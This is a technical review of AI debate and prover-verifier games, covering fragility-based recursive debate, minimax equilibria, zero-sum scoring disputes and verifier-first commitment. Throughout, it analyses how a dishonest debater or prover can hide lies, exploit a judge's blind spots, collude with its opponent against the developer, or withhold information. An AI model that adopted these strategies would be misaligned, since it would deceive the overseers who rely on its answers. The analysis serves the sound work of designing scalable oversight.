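The completeness result, Theorem 4.1 of Li and colleagues, states that an honest Alice always wins if she can work out the subclaims for each split, answer every subclaim correctly at every level, and keep the fragility of each split at or below ρ. Her correct answers combine into her correct conclusion, so she passes the first check. The limit on fragility ensures that she passes the second. Whichever subclaim Bob picks, her answer to it is true, so it matches the judge's answer at the end. With 600 subclaims in each split and three rounds, she answers a manageable 1,800 subclaims, whereas the full tree ends in 216 million questions.

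Theorem 4.2, the soundness result, states that if Alice's answer to the original question is wrong, she loses with probability at least 1/ρ^*d*, whatever strategy she uses.

If Alice's current claim is false but she has passed both checks, some of her answers to the subclaims must be wrong, because correct answers would have combined into the true conclusion. Reversing all of her wrong answers, and no others, would reverse the conclusion, so they form a sensitive block. Bob's weights add up to at least 1 on every sensitive block and to no more than ρ overall, so his random pick lands on one of her wrong answers with probability at least 1/ρ. If it does, Alice has to defend another false claim, and the same reasoning applies to the next round. After *d* rounds, there is at least a 1/ρ^*d* chance that she has either failed a check or given an answer that the judge contradicts.

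The protocol handles obfuscated arguments by never requiring Bob to find an error himself. If Alice claims that a million ranges contain no factor of RSA-2048, a single wrong subclaim would overturn her conclusion, so ρ is a million and she loses because her argument is too fragile. An honest Alice would also lose if her only argument were this fragile.

With ρ = 4 and three rounds, the theorem gives a catch rate of at least 1/64 for each run of the debate, so the developer has to repeat it. If Alice is lying, the probability that she goes uncaught in *n* runs is at most (63/64)^*n*, which falls below 1% at 293 runs. Each run takes one human judgement, so 293 judgements are enough to catch a lie with 99% confidence. That is far fewer than 216 million, but it is still a lot of work for one question. The work also grows quickly with the number of rounds, and with ten rounds the same confidence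 would take about 4.8 million runs.

Repetition creates a problem if the judge makes mistakes. The theorems treat the judge's answer to the last question as true by definition, so an honest Alice never loses. If 1% of the judge's verdicts were random errors, she would get through 293 runs without a loss only about 5% of the time. The developer could tolerate a few losses and compare the loss rate with what honest play would produce, but 1% is close to the 1/64 (about 1.6%) that the developer is trying to detect, so telling them apart would take more runs.

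### Why no protocol of this kind can do much better

Li and colleagues also prove that the number of human judgements their protocol needs is close to the minimum. In Theorem 5.1, they treat Bob and the judge as one checker who sees Alice's whole tree of subclaims, can question her freely, and can use earlier answers to choose each question for human judgement. They assume that the questions at the bottom of the tree are all different and that every split has a fragility of at least ρ. To be right with probability at least 1 − ε, whether the original claim is true or false, the checker then needs at least (1 − 2ε)ρ^*d* human judgements. With ρ = 4, *d* = 3 rounds and 99% reliability, that is 63 judgements. The protocol needs up to 293, which is less than five times the bound.

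The proof reverses the hiding game. It starts with a true claim and the probability that the checker asks each question at the bottom of the tree. However the checker spreads its questions, some set of them would overturn the conclusion if their answers changed, and the checker is unlikely to ask any question in that set. If the checker asks only one question, the chance that it falls in the set is at most 1/64. The proof then changes the human answers to exactly those questions and keeps Alice's statements the same. The claim is now false, but the checker almost always sees the same exchange and gives the same verdict.

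This bound holds only if the checker has no way to learn about human judgement except by asking questions. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) study what is possible with more structure, and they do without Bob. They object that debate assumes two equally able AI models, one of them truthful. In their protocols, a single prover shows that a conclusion follows from a long list of human judgements, and the verifier checks a few of those judgements at random. One group of protocols works if changing a small fraction of the judgements never changes the result. Li and colleagues show that this condition is a special case of low fragility, in which the checker gives every judgement the same weight. In the example with 600 papers, a checker using equal weights would sample from all 600 and catch a lie with probability 1/6. Sampling only from the 400 that Alice counts as support raises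 this to 1/4.

Chen and colleagues need only one question in another setting, where the source of answers is a low-degree polynomial, a function whose values at different points tightly constrain each other. The lower bound doesn't apply there because of this extra structure. The sources they have in mind include databases, which a standard construction can turn into such polynomials. Li and colleagues doubt that methods that look inside the source could work for human judgement, since the judge would in effect have to read the code that produces human judgement.

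### Is honesty dominant for both players?

Li and colleagues infer from completeness and soundness that honest play is a dominant strategy for each player. The inference works for Alice under the conditions of Theorem 4.1, because her honest strategy wins with certainty against every Bob and no other strategy can earn more. Her honest strategy is only weakly dominant, because a lie earns just as much against a Bob who never picks the subclaims that contain it.

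However, if Alice's conclusion is true but she has no sturdy argument for it, she can do better by lying. Suppose that 301 of the 600 papers support the assumption. One error would overturn her conclusion, so an honest split has ρ = 301 and loses immediately. If she instead says that 400 papers support it, she passes the fragility check. She is wrong about 99 of the 400, but in a debate with one round, Bob catches her only about a quarter of the time, so she wins about three debates in four. Theorem 4.2 doesn't apply here, because it covers wrong answers to the original question, not false evidence for a right one.

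The claim is weaker for Bob. In a single debate with ρ = 4 and three rounds, his prescribed sampling catches a lying Alice with probability at least 1/64. A Bob who knew where the errors were would pick a false subclaim in every round and win every time. The prescribed strategy is therefore not a best response to every Alice, which means it isn't dominant. It does provide a guarantee, as the coin toss does in the game with two functions.

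Repeating the game makes Bob's sampling strategy very nearly dominant. When the game repeats 293 times and one catch is enough for Bob to win, sampling wins at least 99% of the time against any Alice whose answer is wrong, so no other strategy could do better by more than one percentage point. Li and colleagues mean this repeated game when they write that Bob wins with overwhelming probability.

In training, this depends on how the developer assigns rewards. If Bob gets one reward for the whole batch of 293 runs, sampling is close to the best he can do. If he gets a reward after every run, he can earn up to 64 times as much by learning the current Alice's habits as by sampling. Training would then push him towards guessing where she usually lies, and he would lose the guarantee if she began to lie somewhere else.

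### Are dominant strategies easier to train?

Li and colleagues state that in practice, training for equilibria in dominant strategies is "much more stable and tractable" than training for Stackelberg equilibria. A plausible reason is that a player can keep moving towards a strategy that is best against every opponent even while the opponent changes, so neither player has to wait for the other to adapt. But the paper cites no evidence for the statement and reports no training runs.

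The closest experiment tested only one of the two protocols. Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, trained a small language model (one billion parameters) on prover-estimator debate, the protocol with the Stackelberg guarantee. The model failed to produce truthful reasoning. That result is consistent with the claim, but it would also be expected if small models trained this way failed under both protocols. A proper test would train the same models under each protocol on the same questions.

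Even a dominant strategy can be hard to learn if it earns only slightly more reward than the alternatives. In a single run with ρ = 4 and three rounds, an honest Alice always wins, and one who hides her errors as well as possible wins 63 times out of 64, so honesty raises her win rate by only about 1.6 percentage points. Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe the same difficulty in prover-estimator debate, where a developer needs on the order of ρ^*d* debates to get a useful training signal. Rewarding whole batches would make the difference much larger, but it would require up to 293 human judgements for each question.

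The protocol may be easier to train for a different reason. Bob's prescribed strategy is to solve an optimisation problem and make a random draw, so a developer could run it as ordinary software. Alice would then face an opponent that never changes, and only one model would need training. This works as long as the players have an exact rule for combining subclaims. In an argument about whether a historical source is reliable or a legal contract is fair, there may be no such rule, and someone has to estimate how much the conclusion depends on each piece of evidence. If a model makes those estimates, the developer has to train that model too, and Alice can exploit its mistakes.

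## What zero-sum payoffs add to the guarantee

In the earlier example of two reviewers who earn money only when their verdicts match, honesty is an equilibrium strategy, but an honest reviewer earns nothing if the other approves a flawed program. In a zero-sum game, a player who follows an equilibrium strategy gets at least the equilibrium payoff whatever the opponent does. Debate protocols usually have zero-sum payoffs, so an equilibrium strategy gives each debater this guarantee, which the reviewers don't have.

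### The minimax theorem

Let u(a, b) be Alice's average payoff when she plays strategy *a* and Bob plays strategy *b*. Bob's payoff is −u(a, b), so he wants to minimize u.

In the earlier game with a bug in one of two functions, suppose Alice gets +1 if the bug survives Bob's single test and −1 if he finds it. If Alice places the bug first and Bob sees where, he tests that function and she gets −1. If Bob commits first to testing one function and Alice sees his choice, she puts the bug in the other one and gets +1.

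When Alice chooses first, she does best to pick the strategy with the best worst case, and her payoff is the "max of min". When Bob chooses first, he picks the strategy that leaves Alice the least to gain from her best reply, and her payoff is the "min of max". Choosing second never hurts, so in any zero-sum game

max_a min_b u(a, b) ≤ min_b max_a u(a, b).

The gap closes if the players can choose at random. A *mixed strategy* assigns a probability to each of a player's options, and an opponent who goes second sees the probabilities but not the result of the draw. Whether Alice or Bob goes first, if that player chooses by tossing a coin, Bob finds the bug half the time and Alice averages 0. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that the two sides of the inequality are equal in every two-player zero-sum game where each player has finitely many options and can use mixed strategies. The number they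 both equal is called the value of the game. A strategy that achieves Alice's maximum and one that achieves Bob's minimum together form a Nash equilibrium.

### Equal payoffs and interchangeable equilibria

Suppose that (a, b) and (a′, b′) are both equilibria. Alice can't gain by switching from *a* to *a′* against *b*, so u(a, b) ≥ u(a′, b). Bob can't lower her payoff by switching from *b′* to *b* against *a′*, so u(a′, b) ≥ u(a′, b′). Together,

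u(a, b) ≥ u(a′, b) ≥ u(a′, b′).

The same reasoning with the two equilibria swapped gives

u(a′, b′) ≥ u(a, b′) ≥ u(a, b).

Both lines can hold only if all four payoffs are equal, so every equilibrium gives Alice the same payoff.

It follows that (a, b′) is an equilibrium too. Alice can't get more than u(a′, b′) against *b′*, because *a′* is a best response to it, and *a* also earns her u(a′, b′). Bob can't push her payoff below u(a, b) when she plays *a*, because *b* is a best response to it, and *b′* also holds her to u(a, b). Playing *a* therefore guarantees Alice at least u(a, b), whatever Bob does.

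This spares debaters the coordination problem that the two reviewers have. If one reviewer has learned to approve everything and the other to reject everything, each is playing a strategy from a different equilibrium, and together they earn nothing. With debaters, a developer could take Alice from one training run and Bob from another, and if both runs ended in equilibrium, the new pair would be in equilibrium too.

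Trained models will at best be near an equilibrium, but the result weakens gradually. If neither player could gain more than ε by switching strategies in either pair, the two pairs' payoffs differ by at most 2ε, and neither player could gain more than 4ε by switching in the swapped pair.

*(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (Kovařík and Carey, 2019) models debaters who each state an answer and then argue. Because the argument is zero-sum, all of its equilibria have the same value. This simplifies the model, since a debater choosing an answer can treat the argument that would follow as a single number.

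### Honest and dishonest answers can tie

Equilibria with the same payoffs can involve different behaviour. Suppose Bob's check in the checking game exposes a lie on 90% of questions, but on the hard 10% the judge can't tell right from wrong even after a check. Alice earns +1 whenever she is honest, and also when she lies on a hard question. If Bob always checks, Alice can be honest every time, or lie on every hard question and be honest on the rest, and both are equilibria. She wins every debate in both cases, so the developer can't tell from the results whether her answers are 100% or 90% correct.

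Kovařík and Carey found similar ties in a model they call feature debate. The world is a list of features, and each feature and the correct answer are numbers between 0 and 1. Both debaters see the whole list and state an answer, then take turns revealing features until each has revealed N. The judge calculates the expected answer using only the revealed features. A debater's payoff is how far the opponent's answer is from the judge's estimate, minus how far their own answer is from it. Kovařík and Carey assume that debaters report features truthfully, because the judge could test a reported feature and punish a lie.

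One debater wants a higher estimate and the other a lower one, and the last to speak has an advantage. Best play leads to an estimate L when the debater who wants a lower estimate speaks last, and H when the other debater does. L can't exceed H, for the same reason that a max-min can't exceed the corresponding min-max. Kovařík and Carey prove that if a random draw decides who starts, the optimal answers are exactly those between L and H.

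This range can be very wide. Suppose the question is whether an odd number of switches are on, and there are too many switches for the debaters to reveal them all. The judge believes that switches are rarely on, but they all are. Each switch that a debater reveals moves the judge from near-certainty in one answer to near-certainty in the other. The last speaker can therefore choose the judge's final estimate by revealing either one more switch or something irrelevant. L is close to 0 and H is close to 1, so almost any answer, true or false, is optimal.

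Such ties have an effect that a developer can measure. If both debaters give optimal answers, the second to argue gains the full distance between the answers. The worst optimal answer is wrong by at least half the distance between L and H. Kovařík and Carey therefore suggest that if reversing the speaking order changes the payoffs a lot, the debate is probably far from tracking the truth.

The digit experiment by Irving and colleagues fits this rule. In the six-pixel games, when the liar didn't have to name a digit in advance, the honest player won 67.4% of the time moving first and 81.5% moving second. When the liar did have to name one, the win rates were 87.4% and 90.4%. Similarly, in the four-pixel games, the gap between moving first and moving second was 17 percentage points without the requirement and 3 points with it. The honest player won more often overall where the order mattered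 less, although this is only one simple game in four settings.

The rule works in only one direction. Suppose the question is whether ten particular switches are all on. They are, so the correct answer is 1. The judge gives each unrevealed switch a 50% chance of being on, and each debater can reveal five features. The honest side can show only five of the switches, while the other side reveals irrelevant features. The judge's estimate is 1/2⁵, or about 0.03, whoever speaks last. That is the only optimal answer, so every equilibrium gives it, and it is almost as wrong as possible. If each debater could reveal ten features, either could show all the switches, and 1 would be the only optimal answer.

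The order also doesn't matter when each feature is independent evidence for or against a conclusion, because each side presents its N strongest points. But the estimate is still wrong if one side has more unpresented evidence than the other.

### Where trained models strain the conditions

Von Neumann's theorem lets players randomise. In principle, a debate in which both players see every message doesn't need this, because there is a best move at each point, as in chess. But Irving and colleagues note that limited capacity can make such a game behave as if information were hidden. Bob may see Alice's whole program but have time to test only one function, so he has to choose unpredictably. Language models can do this because they normally sample their words at random. If the developer turns sampling off, Bob tests the same function every time and Alice can learn to exploit the one he doesn't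 test. Then only the inequality is guaranteed, and the gap between its two sides measures how much a player gains by choosing second.

The theorem also requires that a mixture of two strategies counts as a strategy, which makes the set of strategies convex. Averaging the weights of two neural networks doesn't generally mix their strategies. For example, if one network always tests the first function and another always tests the second, the network with averaged weights won't generally test each function half the time.

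*A Limited-Capacity Minimax Theorem for Non-Convex Games* (2020) offers a partial way around this. The proof starts from an equilibrium between mixtures of networks, shows that mixtures of relatively few networks come close to it, and replaces each small mixture with one larger network, which gives an approximate equilibrium between two single networks. However, the payoff has to be linear in what each network computes. A debate with several turns may not meet this condition, because the probability of a whole exchange is the product of the probabilities of its messages.

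Without convexity, an equilibrium between single networks may not exist. If several exist, they have equal payoffs and are interchangeable, because the proofs above use only the definition of a best response. But a best response must do at least as well as every other network of the permitted size, and a model that no small update can improve may still do worse than one of them. The guarantee also doesn't extend to larger opponents.

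Irving and colleagues suggest using the same weights for both debaters, to keep them evenly matched. If Alice were much stronger than Bob, she might tell lies that he couldn't refute. But the proofs assume that one player can change strategy while the other's strategy stays the same. With shared weights, an update that improves the network's play as Alice may also change its play as Bob. The results still apply if a prompt assigns the network its role and the network is large enough to play the two roles independently. The developer also has to credit each message only with the reward of the role that produced it, because the two rewards in any debate add up to zero. Even then, Bob is likely to share Alice's blind spots because they have the same weights.

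Irving and colleagues also suggest letting each debater read the other's activations, the values its network computes internally, from earlier turns. Bob could then see where Alice put the bug, even if she chose the place at random. This gives Bob the advantage of choosing second, so Alice's payoff falls to the most she can guarantee without randomizing (the max-min over pure strategies). They expect that sharing activations would make intentional lies trivial to discover, though not necessarily to refute.

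Finally, training rewards a model for its average result over many questions. If payoffs are zero-sum on every question, the average is too, so the theorem still applies to it. But an average can hide rare failures, as with the rarely discussed drug in the previous section. If payoffs range from −1 to 1, a pair of models could be within 0.02 of equilibrium while Bob misses every lie on 1% of questions.

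### When checking has a cost

Developers sometimes add other rewards or penalties, such as a penalty for long answers or computing time. The game is then no longer zero-sum unless the opponent receives the opposite amount. Suppose each check in the checking game lowers Bob's payoff by 0.22, and an unchecked lie gives Alice 1.2 and Bob −1.2. Alice's payoff again comes first in each cell.

| | Bob checks | Bob skips |
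|---|---|---|
| Alice is honest | +1, −1.22 | +1, −1 |
| Alice lies | −1, +0.78 | +1.2, −1.2 |

If Alice were always honest, Bob would skip the check to save 0.22, and she would then do better by lying. If she always lied, Bob would check, and she would do better by being honest. So both players randomise in equilibrium, which requires each player's two options to have the same expected payoff.

If Bob checks with probability *c*, Alice earns 1 from honesty and −*c* + 1.2(1 − *c*) = 1.2 − 2.2*c* from lying. The two payoffs are equal when *c* = 0.2/2.2 = 1/11, so Bob checks about 9% of the time.

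If Alice lies with probability *p*, Bob earns 0.78*p* − 1.22(1 − *p*) = 2*p* − 1.22 from checking and −1.2*p* − (1 − *p*) = −1 − 0.2*p* from skipping. These are equal when 2.2*p* = 0.22, so Alice lies 10% of the time. About 9% of all her answers are lies that Bob doesn't catch.

If checks were free, Alice would always be honest in equilibrium. Her lying rate is proportional to the cost of a check, so a cost of 0.022 would bring it down to 1%. A harsher penalty for Alice would not lower that rate. If she lost 3 instead of 1 for each caught lie and Bob's payoffs stayed the same, he would check only about 5% of the time and she would still lie 10% of the time. Paying Bob 3 instead of 1 for each lie he catches, before the cost of the check, would cut her lying rate to about 5%.

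Making the game zero-sum again wouldn't stop Alice from lying. Suppose she receives the 0.22 that Bob loses on each check. Bob's payoffs are the same as before, and she still lies 10% of the time in equilibrium. She lies because checking lowers Bob's payoff, whether or not the two players' payoffs sum to zero.

Alice loses the guarantee of her equilibrium payoff when the payoffs don't sum to zero. That payoff is 1 in the table, but she gets only 0.8 if she lies 10% of the time and Bob always checks. If she receives the cost of each check, the same strategy earns her 1.02 whatever Bob does. This guarantees her payoff but doesn't ensure that her answers are accurate.

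Payoffs that aren't zero-sum can also give the players a reason to cooperate against the developer. In the table, if Alice lied 5% of the time and Bob never checked, she would average 1.01 instead of 1, and he would average −1.01 instead of −1.02. In a single game, Alice would break this deal by lying more, but players who remembered earlier games could enforce it by retaliating. This deal would produce fewer lies than the equilibrium, but Bob would never check. In a zero-sum game, no outcome is better for both players than any other. Irving and colleagues conclude that memory of past debates doesn't change optimal play when payoffs are zero-sum.

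An alternative to zero-sum payoffs is to reward both debaters when both act honestly. But the developer has no independent definition of honesty to apply. The debaters could agree on statements that sound consistent but are all false, and neither would have a reason to expose the other.

### The dispute over zero-sum scoring

Abram Demski argued for a different scoring rule in the Alignment Forum essay *Debate Minus Factored Cognition* because he worried that losing debaters would refuse to concede. If every argument has a rebuttal that sounds convincing at first, a debater with no honest rebuttal left can offer a false one and hope the debate ends there.

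Under Demski's rule, the judge scores every turn. A convincing rebuttal earns 1 point, the player it refutes loses 2, and conceding earns nothing. Suppose the debate ends after each turn with probability *e*, and an honest opponent refutes any false rebuttal if the debate continues. In a zero-sum version, where the refuted player loses 1 point, a false rebuttal earns 1 − (1 − *e*) = *e* on average, which is always better than conceding. Under Demski's rule, the average is 1 − 2(1 − *e*) = 2*e* − 1. With a 10% chance of ending after each turn, a false rebuttal earns 0.1 points on average under the zero-sum rule and loses 0.8 under Demski's.

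Kovařík argued that debate needs zero-sum payoffs. He imagined a debater who notices a fatal flaw that is hard to explain. Pointing it out would raise the debater's chance of winning by 5% but would have a 10% chance of confusing the judge. The debater should speak up if a confused judge declares a draw, but keep quiet if confusion makes both sides lose. Demski accepted this argument against penalising both sides. He also acknowledged that when players aren't already honest, his own game resembles a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, because a player can gain 1 point by making the other lose 2.

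In the replies, Rohin Shah objected that the extra penalty could protect lies. Suppose Alice opens with a lie and Bob has an honest rebuttal. If Alice has more than a 50% chance of countering that rebuttal with a convincing lie, Bob does better to concede than to risk losing 2 points. Demski agreed that this was a serious problem.

Shah also argued that zero-sum scoring already works whenever false rebuttals run out before the debate ends, because the honest side then gets the last word. If they never run out, and even honest arguments always have a convincing rebuttal, nothing in the game lets the players distinguish honesty from dishonesty, so no scoring rule could make honesty the only equilibrium. Between these extremes, Shah expected honesty usually to score well, but some dishonest strategies to score equally well.

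Demski replied that Shah's proof for the honest side required Bob to dispute one of Alice's own claims. Bob could instead start a separate argument that never reaches anything the judge can check. He might say that 2 + 2 is 5 because 2 + 3 is 6, and defend that with a similar claim about 2 + 4. Shah preferred rules that make each debater respond to the other's argument, but suggested the judge could also explore both arguments, which would take twice the work.

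Beth Barnes raised the standard objection that debaters might collude if the payoffs aren't zero-sum. Demski thought this treated the training process too much like a person. If a developer trains two models on the Prisoner's Dilemma and rewards each only for its immediate result, they learn to defect, even though both would do better by cooperating. But Demski's reply doesn't answer Shah's objection, because if Bob concedes to avoid losing 2 points, he is following his own interest and doesn't need an agreement with Alice.

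Demski eventually conceded that he had given little reason to prefer his rule. He still thought that false rebuttals might be harder for models to find during training than true ones. But in that case liars would tend to run out of rebuttals anyway, and he concluded that the situation would have to be "pretty weird" for the extra penalty to help.

In his essay, Demski also pointed out that both players can be honest under his scoring rule. If developers had a tool that detected lying inside a neural network, they could penalise lying in both players. In a debate where one side has to defend a false answer, the same penalty might stop training from making progress. This is an advantage over debates with assigned sides, but it doesn't depend on his scoring rule, because Irving and colleagues already let both debaters give the same answer.

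Irving and colleagues had anticipated the problem of players who are behind, and suggested rewarding players by the margin of victory, which keeps the game zero-sum. Suppose honest play would leave Alice with a score of −0.2, while a misleading argument has a 30% chance of raising her score to 0.5 and a 70% chance of lowering it to −0.8. If only winning counts, the misleading argument gives her a 30% chance of winning instead of none. If she receives the score itself and Bob receives its negative, the misleading argument lowers her average from −0.2 to −0.41. Under this change, the judge must also decide how far ahead the winner is.

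## Who commits first in prover-verifier games

In a zero-sum game where both players can randomise, each player can guarantee the same payoff whether they commit first or second. A prover-verifier game isn't zero-sum, and the judge (the verifier) is one of the players, so the order matters. If the verifier commits first, every equilibrium can be a reliable way of checking proofs, but if the prover commits first, its best strategy can be to reveal nothing.

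### The game

*Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) introduced the game for yes-or-no questions. In one example, an image contains a single plus sign, either blue or red, and the question is whether it is blue. The verifier is a neural network that can process only part of the image. The prover, another network, sees the whole image and sends one message, such as the coordinates of the plus. The verifier then gives a probability that the answer is yes.

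Let *x* be the image, *z* the message and *y* the right answer, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. Let v(y | x, z) be the probability that the verifier gives to the answer *y*. Training pushes each network to minimise its own loss, averaged over many images:

verifier's loss = average of −log v(y | x, z)

prover's loss = average of −log v(1 | x, z)

The verifier's loss is low when it gives the right answer a high probability. The prover's loss is low when the verifier gives "yes" a high probability, whatever the truth. With logarithms to base 2, the loss is 0.15 bits if the answer in question gets a probability of 90%, 3.3 bits if it gets 10%, and infinite if it gets 0%.

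The prover gains from a yes whether the plus is blue or red, but the verifier gains only if it is blue. Anil and colleagues look for a protocol with no errors. Completeness then means that some prover can get a yes for every blue plus, and soundness means that no prover can get a yes for a red one. The rule "say yes only if there is a blue plus at the coordinates in the message" meets both conditions.

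### Eight orders of play

In every version of the game, the prover sends its message before the verifier answers. The versions differ in when each player commits to a strategy, and in whether the players learn the question before or after committing. If they commit at the same time, the relevant equilibrium is Nash. Otherwise, it is a Stackelberg equilibrium led by whoever commits first. The table gives the results Anil and colleagues report.

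| Order | Is every complete and sound protocol an equilibrium? | Is every equilibrium complete and sound? | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both players together, question | Yes | No | The verifier may ignore the prover |
| Question, both players together | No | No | The verifier needs no proof |
| Verifier, prover, question | Yes | Yes | Nothing |
| Verifier, question, prover | Yes | Yes | Nothing |
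| Question, verifier, prover | No | No | The verifier needs no proof |
| Prover, verifier, question | No | No | The prover reveals nothing |
| Prover, question, verifier | No | No | The verifier needs no proof |
| Question, prover, verifier | No | No | The verifier needs no proof |

In four of the eight orders, the verifier chooses its strategy after it knows the question and its answer. It can then adopt the rule "always say yes" if the plus is blue and "always say no" if it is red, which gives it zero loss even though it has learned nothing about checking proofs. A verifier that memorises the answers to its training questions does nearly the same thing.

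Anil and colleagues also conclude that complete and sound protocols are not equilibria in these four orders. Their argument doesn't establish this, because such a protocol gives the verifier a loss of zero, just as the constant answer does, so the verifier has no reason to abandon the protocol.

Suppose half of the pluses are blue and the verifier can't tell the colour without help. When the prover leads, it first commits to a way of writing messages. The verifier then works out how often each message goes with a blue plus, and answers with that probability.

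If the prover sends a blank message for every image, the verifier can only give a 50% chance that the plus is blue, and the prover's loss is 1 bit. If the messages let the verifier answer 90% on half of the images and 10% on the other half, the loss rises to about 1.7 bits. If the messages always reveal the colour, the verifier gives every red plus a 0% chance of being blue, and the loss is infinite.

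The verifier's average answer is 50% in all three cases, because half of the pluses are blue and its probabilities are accurate. The prover can only spread the answers out around that average, and the logarithm falls more when a probability drops below 50% than it rises when the probability goes the same distance above, so the prover does best by revealing nothing. This is the idea behind Theorem 1, which states that when the prover leads, reaching an equilibrium is neither necessary nor sufficient for a complete and sound protocol. Anil and colleagues call the failure "flood-the-zone", after the propaganda tactic of putting out so much misinformation that people can't tell what is true.

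This failure depends on the loss function. If the prover's reward were simply the probability that the verifier answers yes, the reward would average 50% whatever messages the prover sent, and the prover would have no reason to inform the verifier or to withhold information from it. Prover-estimator debate, covered below, has different payoffs, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues deliberately let the prover commit first.

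When the prover and verifier commit to their strategies at the same time, one Nash equilibrium is for the prover to always send a blank message and the verifier to always answer 50%. Neither player gains by changing strategy alone, because the verifier learns nothing from a message that never changes, and the prover can't influence a verifier that ignores its message.

By Theorem 3, a complete and sound protocol is also always a Nash equilibrium in this order. If the verifier says yes only when it finds a blue plus at the given coordinates, and the prover sends the right coordinates for every blue plus, the verifier makes no mistakes, so it can't improve. The prover can't improve either, because it already gets a yes for every blue plus and can't get one for a red plus. But the players may end up in a different equilibrium.

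### Why it helps if the verifier leads

Theorem 2 covers the two orders in which the verifier commits first and the players learn the question later. It states that the equilibria are exactly the complete and sound protocols. The theorem assumes that the verifier has at least one complete and sound strategy available, which Anil and colleagues call v*. A complete and sound protocol is an equilibrium for the same reasons as in the simultaneous game. They show that nothing else can be an equilibrium as follows:

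1. If the verifier commits to v*, the prover replies with a valid proof whenever one exists. The verifier then answers every question correctly, so its loss is zero.
2. Suppose the verifier commits to a strategy that isn't complete. For some question whose answer is yes, no message makes the verifier certain of yes, so its loss is above zero.
3. Suppose the verifier commits to a strategy that isn't sound. For some question whose answer is no, there is a message that can get a yes. The prover's best reply includes that message, so the verifier's loss is again above zero.
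4. In both cases the verifier would have done better by committing to v*, so its strategy was not the best one for a leader.

Having the verifier commit first rules out the equilibrium in which it ignores the prover. In the simultaneous game, the verifier judges its options against the messages the prover is already sending. When it commits first, it judges each option by the messages the prover would send in response, and the prover will send proofs if the verifier commits to reading them.

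In this game, the verifier's loss falls from 1 bit to zero when it commits first to checking the coordinates, because the prover also benefits from a yes when the claim is true. Committing first doesn't help every judge or checker, and Bob gained nothing from it in the checking game.

Step 1 has a gap if the prover commits before it learns the question. A sound verifier assigns zero probability to blue when the plus is red, so the prover's loss on those images is infinite whatever it sends. This makes its average loss infinite under every strategy, so all of its strategies tie, including one that sends nonsense when the plus is blue. The argument works only if the prover breaks this tie by sending valid proofs. Step 3 has a similar gap, because a prover whose average loss is already infinite gains nothing by exploiting a weakness on some other image.

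The gap closes if the prover learns the question before it commits. It then minimises its loss on each image separately, and when the image is a blue plus, a valid proof gives it a strictly lower loss than nonsense does. In practice, neural networks of the kind Anil and colleagues use never give an answer a probability of exactly zero, so the losses stay finite.

The theorem also can't cover questions that never come up. If the distribution of questions gives an image zero probability, the verifier isn't penalized for being wrong about it.

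### Protocols that sometimes make mistakes

Theorem 2 assumes that a protocol without errors exists. Hammond and Adam-Day point out that this is restrictive, because a verifier that never accepts a false claim can settle only problems in NP, however many messages the players exchange. A verifier that doesn't randomise has the same limit. Interactive proofs can settle any problem in PSPACE because their verifiers ask random questions and tolerate a small risk of accepting a false claim.

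Hammond and Adam-Day therefore use the weaker standard from the first section, under which a protocol is valid if its completeness and soundness errors add up to less than 1. Their Proposition 7 states that under this standard, even when the verifier commits first, a valid protocol might not be an equilibrium and an equilibrium might not be valid.

Their counterexample has four questions, numbered 0 to 3, and the answer is yes for the odd numbers. The prover can choose among three strategies, each of which sends a number as its message:

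| Question | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strategy A | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Strategy B | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Strategy C | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

The verifier always accepts message 1 and never accepts message 3. It also accepts either message 2, with probability 5/8, or message 0, with probability 3/8.

If the prover uses strategy A, the verifier always accepts the odd numbers, so the completeness error is 0. None of the three strategies sends message 1 for an even number, so the verifier accepts an even number with probability at most 5/8. The errors add up to 5/8, and the protocol is valid. But the prover gains by switching to strategy B, which raises the chance of a yes on question 2 from 3/8 to 5/8. So a valid protocol isn't necessarily an equilibrium, because the prover can still gain by using up more of the error that the protocol tolerates. (The paper's own table of messages misprints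 strategy A, but its formula gives the values shown here.)

The paper's example for the other direction doesn't work as printed. In the claimed equilibrium, the prover uses strategy C and sends message 3 for question 3. But all of the verifier's options accept message 1, so the prover would switch to strategy B, which always gets a yes on question 3 and does equally well on the other questions.

Even so, there is good reason to doubt that equilibria are always valid, because the verifier minimises its average loss, while validity depends on its worst errors. These aims can conflict even in a game where the prover's message makes no difference. Suppose there are two true claims and ten false ones, and the verifier can mix eleven rules. Rule 1 is right about every claim except one true and one false claim, each of which comes up 1% of the time. The other true claim comes up 49% of the time,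 and the other nine false claims share the remaining 49% equally. Each of the other ten rules accepts everything except one of the false claims.

If the verifier picks one of those ten rules at random, it accepts every true claim and accepts each false one with probability 90%. The error rates add up to 0.9, so this strategy is valid, although not very useful. But the verifier's average loss is lowest when it uses rule 1 about 96% of the time. It then rejects the rare true claim and accepts the rare false one, each 96% of the time, which is far from valid.

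Hammond and Adam-Day restore the link by changing the losses. In their protocol, called nip (for neural interactive proof), the players can exchange many messages, so the verifier can ask questions. The losses use the worst case on each side:

verifier's loss = highest error rate on any true claim + highest error rate on any false claim

prover's loss = highest error rate on any true claim − highest error rate on any false claim

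The verifier's loss is now the sum of the completeness and soundness errors, so a protocol is valid when that loss is below 1. By Theorem 8, if a valid protocol exists, the valid protocols are exactly the approximate equilibria in which the verifier commits first.

The theorem counts a pair of strategies as an approximate equilibrium if each player is within a certain distance of its best loss. For the prover, that distance is 1 minus the smallest total error that any valid protocol achieves. If the best protocol has a total error of 0.1, the prover can be almost 0.9 away from its best loss, and an approximate equilibrium can have a total error of 0.95. The theorem separates protocols that do better than a coin toss from those that don't, but it doesn't show that the errors are small.

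The new losses are also harder to train on, because a finite set of examples may not include the worst question. As one alternative, Hammond and Adam-Day add a third player, an adversary that picks the true claim and the false claim on which the verifier does worst. They prove that this leaves the equilibria unchanged if the verifier commits first, the prover second and the adversary last. The adversary must be able to produce any possible question and its right answer.

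### Helpful and sneaky provers

In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024), the verifier checks a written solution instead of answering yes or no to a question. The prover, a language model, writes solutions to school maths problems with known answers, and the verifier scores each solution between 0 and 1 for how likely it is to be correct.

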